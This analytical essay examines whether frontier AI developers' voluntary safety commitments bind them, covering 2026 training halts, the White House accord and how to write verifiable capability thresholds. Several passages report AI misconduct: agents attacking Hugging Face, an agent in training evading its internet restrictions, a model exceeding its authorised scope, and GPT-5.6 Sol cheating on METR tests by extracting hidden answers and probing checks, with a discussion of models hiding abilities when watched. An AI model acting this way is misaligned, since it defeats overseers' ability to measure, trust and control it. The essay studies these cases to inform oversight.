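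These commitments came without inspectors or penalties. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have protected its weights well without disclosing it, but its rivals had no way to tell.

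Companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, one Chinese, promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would define an intolerable level of risk in its framework, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Four more companies signed later. By the end of 2025, twelve had published a framework, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about it. Google replied that it was keeping its promises.

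Putting a number in a promise doesn't help if outsiders can't see the records needed to check it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received that computing power.

### Escape clauses

Anthropic published the first of the company frameworks in September 2023. In this if-then commitment, the company said it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Dario Amodei sees this sort of imitation as the way competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls it a "Race to the Top" and says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which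 of Anthropic's practices won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He bases this on his own experience and gives no figures. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading a race to the top also draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence.

Escape clauses spread among developers, as the frameworks had. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a clause that requires it to confirm that the risks have really changed, announce any adjustment to its safeguards,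 and stay more protective than the rival. Each developer decides for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies using its clause.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that one-sided commitments no longer made sense while competitors were advancing rapidly. The game between two developers predicts this outcome for a one-sided promise, and Anthropic could release itself from the pledge by editing its own document.

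Amodei still makes a narrower promise in his essay, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on the company's own belief, and thezvi sees no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong.

### The halts of 2026

In the same year, both companies held back work at some cost to themselves.

| When | Company | What it held back | Reason or occasion |
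|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | It considered the model too dangerous for the public |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models; its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training had slipped past its internet restrictions |
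| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining, the first long stage of training, of its next model | It wanted better security for its weights and better alignment |

The company chose when to begin each of these halts, what to include and when it had done enough, and no outsider could have stopped it from resuming the next day, so none of them was a commitment. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which left the judgment to OpenAI. In a post of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI counts the September pause as a "real competitive cost" and says that it does not know what standards its rivals apply.

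Anthropic's delay is the most interesting of the five because no accident forced it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company put off pretraining by at least six weeks and would wait longer if needed. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

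Outsiders could see neither Anthropic's original date for pretraining a new base model nor the postponed one. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, complains about this but also points to the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had put off the pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the company had a legal reason to report the delay truthfully. But the law did not prevent Anthropic from shortening the delay, as long as it did not lie about it.

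A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic was pausing only because its chips were due for other work at that point in its cycle. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third thought that Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for such a small gain, but might do so once it was within a few months of superintelligence. Leskelä finds the same flaw in using reputation as collateral.

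How much Anthropic gave up is also uncertain. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". While its next training run was on hold, the company kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

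A halt can do some good even if it binds nobody. If the developers are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, one developer's visible sacrifice gives the others some reason to be careful too.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 covers each company's internal practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls, and an independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories add that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

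Trump called the accord morally binding. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new regulatory requirements, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. On the day of the signing, Gold and Talcott (2026) asked in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* how anyone would enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* found no common auditor and no single way of testing in the text, so each company can choose its own auditor and methods.

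At first the accord had no dates either. A government task force took charge of it and adopted a charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force met the companies and set deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

- by 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls;
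- by 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls;
- also by 31 January, it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. That seems fair, because for the first time a company could clearly fail to do what it signed, by not having an auditor on 31 December. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no penalty for missing a date and no deadline for finishing an audit. Nobody has yet defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover. As of early December 2026, neither deadline has passed.

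Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access close to an employee's. Both companies have let evaluators in, but thezvi judges that the access falls short of what they promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

### What could hold a promise in place

A developer can make its promise depend on its rivals' promises. OpenAI did so in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. In 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches dismissed as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That criticism applies to a loose statement of intent, because each company can wait forever for the others to act.

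An entry-into-force threshold removes the reason to wait for a rival to sign first. In the earlier game, two developers get 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both race. If a pledge to be careful, backed by a large enough penalty, takes effect only once both have signed, a developer can sign without risk. It gets 3 if its rival also signs, and if the rival does not, it may still race and gets 1 as before.

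When more developers are involved, a pledge needs a rule for how many must sign before it takes effect. If all of them must sign, any one company can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because several have refused. If fewer are enough, a company can stay out and race while the others are careful. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough rich ones to account for 55% of the rich world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. It took effect in 2005 without the United States, then the largest emitter. A pledge among AI developers could count shares of computing power instead of emissions, so that a group of small companies could not bring it into force by themselves.

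A bond large enough to deter a developer from breaking a promise would be hard to raise. Suppose that breaking the promise would be worth $10 billion to the developer and that outsiders would notice half the time. The bond would have to be at least $20 billion, about a quarter of Anthropic's share offering in November, which Tech Trenches puts at $81 billion. A developer could hardly spare that much cash, but it might pledge its own shares. Someone would still have to rule on whether a breach had occurred. No frontier developer has posted such a bond.

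A contract lets a court make that ruling, but rivals who sign a contract can also agree to cancel it. If all the developers came to prefer racing, they could release one another, and no one would be left to sue. To prevent this, they could give an outsider, such as a government or a charity, the right to enforce the contract and veto any change to it.

A statute binds even companies that would never have signed a voluntary commitment. American law already covers some broken promises, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive the public. But a company that announces a weaker policy before following it, as Anthropic did in February, has probably deceived nobody. A statute could write the promise into law so that the company could not rewrite it. Amodei argues for legislation partly on these grounds, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large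 tech companies as a complete solution".

### A model in which developers choose whether to be bound

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to compare a law that punishes every developer that takes risks with one that punishes only those that had promised not to. Two developers race to finish a product in about 100 rounds of work. Safety precautions cost a developer 1 per round, and skipping them raises its speed from 1 to 1.5. The developers divide a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, which they share if they tie. A developer that skips the precautions loses everything with probability *r*, the risk of a disaster.

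The average payoffs per round for the developer in each row are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 152.4 × (1 − *r*) | 77 × (1 − *r*) |

Two safe developers each get half the prize spread over 100 rounds (50), plus half the market (2), minus the cost of safety (1), for a total of 51. If the risk is 60%, an unsafe developer's payoff falls to about 61 against a safe rival and 31 against an unsafe one, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

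Two developers do better by both being safe whenever *r* is above about 34%. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will prefer to be unsafe until *r* reaches about 78%. Between those figures, such developers choose to be unsafe even though both would do better if both were safe. Below 34%, both developers gain from taking the risk, and in the model a rule against it only does harm.

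Han and colleagues model developers who can promise each other to act safely before the race begins. The promise counts only if both make it. There are five types of developer. Two keep the promise, but only one of them punishes a partner that cheats. A third promises and cheats, a fourth refuses to promise and races openly, and a fifth refuses but acts safely anyway. Punishment slows the cheat down, and the punisher loses some speed too. The researchers calculated how common each type would be in the long run in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

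In the model, most developers refused to promise and raced openly when the risk was low. At moderate risk, developers that kept their promises and punished cheats took over, and at high risk most developers were safe without any promise. Punishing all unsafe conduct worked less well than punishing only broken promises. If punishment was effective and barely slowed the punisher, it suppressed risk-taking that was beneficial under the model's assumptions. If it slowed the punisher a lot, more developers remained unsafe at moderate risk. The promise works because developers that make it act safely only with a partner who has also made it, so those that refuse cannot exploit them. Some cheats survived when punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat. Results were similar when an outside institution punished cheats, though a weaker penalty produced less safety.

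The model leaves out harm to the public, which matters most for frontier AI. In the model, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, so "beneficial" means beneficial to the racers. Suppose, using the same numbers, that a disaster also did the public harm equal to ten times the prize. Joint racing would then be worth its risk only when *r* was below about 4.5%, instead of 34%. Between those two figures, developers would still gain by declining to promise, and the rule against punishing them would protect conduct that endangers everyone else. A voluntary scheme suits risks that fall mainly on the company, but the case for binding unwilling developers is much stronger when the risk is a catastrophe.

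The model also assumes that a developer sees when its partner cheats and can slow that partner down, but neither is true of AI companies today. A handful of real developers also can't learn by copying the survivors of earlier races if the first disaster might leave no survivors.

### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to develop their products more slowly closely resembles a cartel. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers could reply that, unlike the carmakers, they would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a safety technology. American courts have been unreceptive to that kind of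 argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers ban competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Companies have lawful ways to coordinate despite competition law. They may lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and obeying it is not a conspiracy. Congress could exempt a particular safety agreement. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, though this doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Common safety standards are also much easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development, and the accord provides for its signatories to meet and write standards. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact on pace, but a much smaller one to a government-imposed limit.

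### Rivals abroad

A promise among American companies does not bind Chinese ones. Partly for this reason, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", since authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. At that estimate, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead, and a company could not repeat it with every model unless its Chinese rivals also slowed down.

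A common argument for keeping a lead is that it gives developers time to work on safety. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and wants tighter chip export controls to preserve its position. Thezvi thinks the lead is more secure than Amodei does, and that China would be less likely to advance the frontier if American companies stopped doing so. Neither can be sure, because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would progress without American models to learn from. A commitment could account for this uncertainty by applying only while the measured gap stays above an agreed size, but the developers would need someone they all trusted to measure it.

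### Rules that favour their authors

Some critics think the leading companies want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Tech Trenches makes this case against Anthropic in detail. The law that Amodei proposes would require government testing, an embedded evaluator and a wait before a company used its newest model to build the next. A company that has just sold shares worth tens of billions of dollars can afford this, while a laboratory trying to catch up would bear the same costs with much less money. Han and colleagues note that heavy regulation tends to favour big firms over start-ups.

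The newsletter's strongest evidence is a draft bill, reported by Politico in October, that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further. By then, Anthropic had said it would change the draft's language on state law.

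Two features of Amodei's proposed law partly answer the charge that he wants regulation to shield his company from competition. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, and he says that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. The charge is stronger against some rules than others. An audit costs a small laboratory nearly as much as a large one, so it is a heavier burden on the small one. A limit on how fast the most capable models may improve falls mostly on the companies that have them, and gives the others time to catch up. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay names no bill text, sponsor or committee for that limit, so nobody can yet compare what he proposes in public with what his company would accept in law.

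## Writing a milestone that outsiders can verify

Anthropic's postponed training run already has a milestone of sorts, adequate security and alignment, but as Tech Trenches complains, the company alone decides what is adequate. The law Amodei proposes has a similar gap. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), it would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. Someone would have to decide how large an increase in power counts as significant and which test to measure it with.

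### What to measure

| What the milestone measures | Can outsiders check it? | How close is it to the danger? | How could a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Fairly easily, from chips and running time | Distant | Use more efficient training methods |
| **Capability** | With access to the model | Close, if the test resembles the dangerous task | Submit a weaker version, or make little effort to bring out its abilities |
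| **A safeguard's performance** | With access and skilled attackers | Close, for the attacks tried | Choose easy attacks |
| **AI's share of AI research** | Only with internal records | Close to the danger of runaway self-improvement | Pick a favourable definition of "share" |
| **An accepted safety case** | Acceptance easily, quality with difficulty | Depends on the argument | Find a lenient reviewer |

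Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends such thresholds as a first filter that identifies which models regulators should test and spares start-ups the expense of testing, but concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk.

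Training compute has since become a worse proxy. In 2026 METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If developers get more capability from each calculation every month, a fixed limit on training compute permits increasingly dangerous models.

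Capability tests measure something closer to what people fear. Amodei would rather have an agency set capability thresholds than have the law cap the computing power used for capability research, according to UA.News. But thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic has not named a concrete measure.

A developer can test a safeguard by hiring a "red team" to attack it, and can approve the safeguard only if the attacks fail. If 300 independent attempts all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attempts of that kind would succeed. But a real attacker may try a different kind of attack, and needs to succeed only once.

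A safety case sets out a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Britain has required one from offshore oil platform operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. For an AI model, the main claim might be that releasing it won't lead to a catastrophe. The developer could use capability tests to argue that the model lacks the necessary abilities, or red-team results to argue that safeguards would stop anyone from using them. Outsiders can easily find out whether a reviewer accepted the case, but not whether the reviewer was right to. Thezvi raises this problem about the risk reports that Amodei's law would require, asking who would audit them and decide whether they are good enough. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps a separate one as its real policy.

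A drafter can combine these measures. Compute is good enough for choosing which models need testing, the results of a capability test can determine whether a restriction applies, and an accepted safety case can justify lifting it.

### The if-then commitment

The frameworks that developers began publishing in 2023 mostly follow a pattern that Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop it, explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model until they are. His main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer may offer such a model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer can't meet these conditions, it should not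 deploy or keep the model.

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same if-then commitment. Those who expect the capability soon can expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive lose little beyond the cost of testing.

Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. In his main text, the model must give a malicious person a "substantial chance" of success. His notes suggest this could mean a chance above 10% for someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The ideal test would ask such people to build and release a weapon with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can give novices laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use harmless materials, or simply quiz the model on biology and chemistry.

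Quizzes and other tests that are easy to run are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. A model that does badly in a quiz is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but one that does well may still be a poor adviser. Even a bad result can mislead, because the same model may do better with different prompts, more tools or further training. Karnofsky therefore wants skilled people to try hard to get the best performance out of the model. He also suggests a buffer, so that the safeguards become due when tests show that the model is near the tripwire.

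### From a vague threshold to a testable clause

Suppose a developer promises, "If a model could significantly help a novice to make a biological weapon, we will strengthen our safeguards." The developer could later dispute the meaning of "significantly", "novice" and "strengthen". The following illustrative clause, which no developer has adopted, uses Karnofsky's figures and leaves less to argue about.

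- Test: sixty people with a college education and no laboratory experience attempt a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks, which biologists have matched to the hardest steps. They may use the internet and a version of the model that does not refuse requests.
- Tester: a laboratory that the regulator chooses. It may publish its results without the developer's approval.
- Frequency: the laboratory gives each new model a written exam before the developer uses it internally, and repeats the exam every three months. If the model does as well as human experts, the trial with sixty people begins.
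- Pass mark: if no more than one person completes the tasks, the model is below the threshold. If eleven or more do, it has crossed the threshold.
- Unclear result: if two to ten people succeed, the developer must apply the safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold. The same holds while the trial is running.

The pass mark comes from Karnofsky's 10%. If the true success rate were exactly 10%, the expected number of successes among sixty people would be six. There would be one success or none in about 1.4% of trials, and eleven or more in about 3.4%. One success or none is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 10%, and eleven or more is good evidence that it is above. Two to ten successes would be inconclusive. Testing 600 people would narrow the inconclusive range from 3–17% to about 8–12%, but would cost roughly ten times as much. A complete clause would also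 need a control group working without the model, as Karnofsky proposes, to show how much the model contributed.

The tester's right to publish matters. METR (2026) released its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI's communications and legal staff had approved the text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

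### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

A number alone does not make a threshold testable. Anthropic has set a threshold for the danger that AI will speed up its own development. The company reaches it when AI accelerates its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe it had reached the threshold.

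METR estimated in its report of 5 November that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report on where the company stands against its own policy, according to his statement as reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

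Both sides can defend their position because the threshold leaves several choices open, including which models to count. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's benchmark estimate rose to 1.9 because it included models the company had not released. The estimate's 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, contains the threshold of 2.

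Another choice is how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. METR's best guess is about 80%. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, and the company would still be below its threshold. The baseline also matters. METR thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. A developer that relied on its employees' impressions could get almost any answer. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence.

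A better clause would have named the benchmark, the models, the baseline years and the method of attribution in advance. It would also have given METR the right to publish its evidence. Anthropic removed from the public report most of what METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

### How early the trigger must come

Testing takes time, and so does putting safeguards in place, and the models improve meanwhile. The trigger therefore has to sit below the dangerous level. Suppose that capability doubles every *D* months, that tests take place every *T* months, and that a response takes *R* months. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger on the day of a test. Capability then grows for *T* months before the next test and for another *R* months before the response is complete. To keep it from passing the dangerous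 level in that time, the drafter needs

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−(*T* + *R*)/*D*).

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months. If tests run every three months and a response takes one month, up to four months can pass between a model reaching the trigger and the response taking effect. Capability doubles once in that time, so the trigger must be half the dangerous level. If the danger began at 160 hours, about a month's work for one person, the trigger would be 80 hours.

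| Case | *D* | *T* | *R* | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 4 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Monthly tests | 4 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| A six-month trial before the response | 4 | 3 | 7 | 18% |
| Capability grows twice as fast | 2 | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Capability grows three times as fast | 1⅓ | 3 | 1 | 12.5% |

The third row shows why the specimen clause applies the safeguards while the laboratory trial runs. If a developer could wait six months for the result before applying them, the trigger would have to be so low that it would catch many harmless models.

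The calculation assumes smooth growth, but capability rises in steps as new models are released. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. One such release would use up the whole margin, so testing every new model before anyone uses it is safer than relying on a calendar. The calculation also assumes that growth continues during the response. If the developer stopped training and froze the model as soon as it reached the trigger, the margin would need to cover only growth in the three months between tests, and the trigger could rise to 59%.

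It also assumes that "half the dangerous level" is meaningful. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. A higher score indicates a better model but not how much better. A time horizon at least has a natural unit, the hour, but nobody knows whether the danger begins at 160 hours, or whether going from 80 to 160 hours adds as much danger as going from 10 to 20.

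Finally, the calculation treats the test result as exact. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A cautious clause would compare the top of the interval with the trigger, which would put Opus 4.6 only just below the 80-hour trigger.

### How tests fail

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

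| Treatment of the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's normal method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The first value is far below an 80-hour trigger, the second just below it, and the third far above it. METR considered none of them robust. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. A clause that relied on the time horizon would have had to specify beforehand how to treat cheating.

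Tests also become less informative as models improve. METR estimates a model's ability by finding tasks that it can do and tasks that it can't, so when a model solves some of the hardest tasks, METR loses its upper bound. In November METR responded with longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still describes the capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

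Outsiders can most easily verify tasks that a computer scores, but developers can also most easily train models on such tasks, so the scores may overstate what the models can do on other tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this has already happened. He reports that, in OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, the length of real research tasks that models complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. If he is right, a trigger based on benchmark scores will fire too early. Tasks that people must judge are closer to real research, but the results depend on who the judges are.

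A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often did so and reasoned about the test environment. METR did not report that the model had hidden its abilities, but a model that recognises a test could in principle do so, or behave well only while people are watching. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since they could have learned to avoid detection. A pass mark such as "no misconduct in 1,000 tests" is therefore weak evidence unless the examiner can also see how the developer trained and monitored the model.

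For all these reasons, developers sometimes cannot say whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not confirmed the need. That July, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with ChatGPT Agent. Karnofsky had expected this difficulty, writing that it will probably never be possible to "fully rule out" that a model has a tripwire capability.

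### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity does not become less useful over time as benchmarks do. For each token (a word or part of one), the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and a lower value means better predictions.

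| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further "transformative capabilities", of an unknown kind |

(The probabilities in the second column assume natural logarithms, which researchers normally use.)

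One advantage of using perplexity as a trigger is that a developer can calculate it throughout pretraining, so the margin no longer has to account for the three-month wait between tests. Another is that the developer doesn't have to guess which abilities will matter. Cotra, speaking as an outside evaluator, called perplexity a natural measure for limits on the pace of development.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. The most serious is that perplexity doesn't reflect progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increased what models could do without lowering their perplexity. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are almost level on OpenAI's graph, although nearly three years separate them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period. It would also encourage developers to stop pretraining just short of the limit and put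 their effort into later training.

Developers also can't easily compare their scores, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the length of the file removes the difference. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests roughly this, using bits per byte. Developers would still need a common text. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders don't have. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are comparable only because Microsoft also uses OpenAI's way of dividing text.

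Perplexity scores are also hard to interpret. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about, so nobody can say in advance which score is dangerous. And some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but only a fifth if it were 0.3. Equal drops in perplexity may therefore reflect very different gains in capability.

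The proposal is unfinished as a milestone. Pachocki wants developers to stay behind a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he names no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as finding nothing on how anyone would measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. OpenAI's statement of 30 November adds only that the first criterion should concern how well people can monitor a model, and that other evaluations should accompany perplexity. For now, perplexity would work better as a signal to test a model, used instead of compute or alongside it, than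 as the threshold itself.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Under some rules, development continues unless somebody shows that a model is dangerous. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, for example, would have required the government to persuade a judge before halting a model. OpenAI's statement puts the burden on the developer, which would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each capability threshold. American law likewise puts the burden on drug makers, who have had to show since 1938 that new medicines are safe and since 1962 that they work.

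The right choice depends partly on the costs of delaying a safe model and of releasing a dangerous one. Suppose that delaying a safe model for a month costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $500 billion. A month's delay is worth it on average if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 500 and a month is enough to find and fix the problem. No regulator could show that every model it wanted to delay had even that chance of being dangerous, so a rule that required proof would let through many models that were worth delaying.

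The developer's incentives are another reason to count unclear results against it. The developer holds most of the evidence and can make the tests better or worse. If unclear results count in its favour, it gains from small trials, old benchmarks and heavy redaction. Counting them against the developer gives it a reason to pay for the trial with 600 people.

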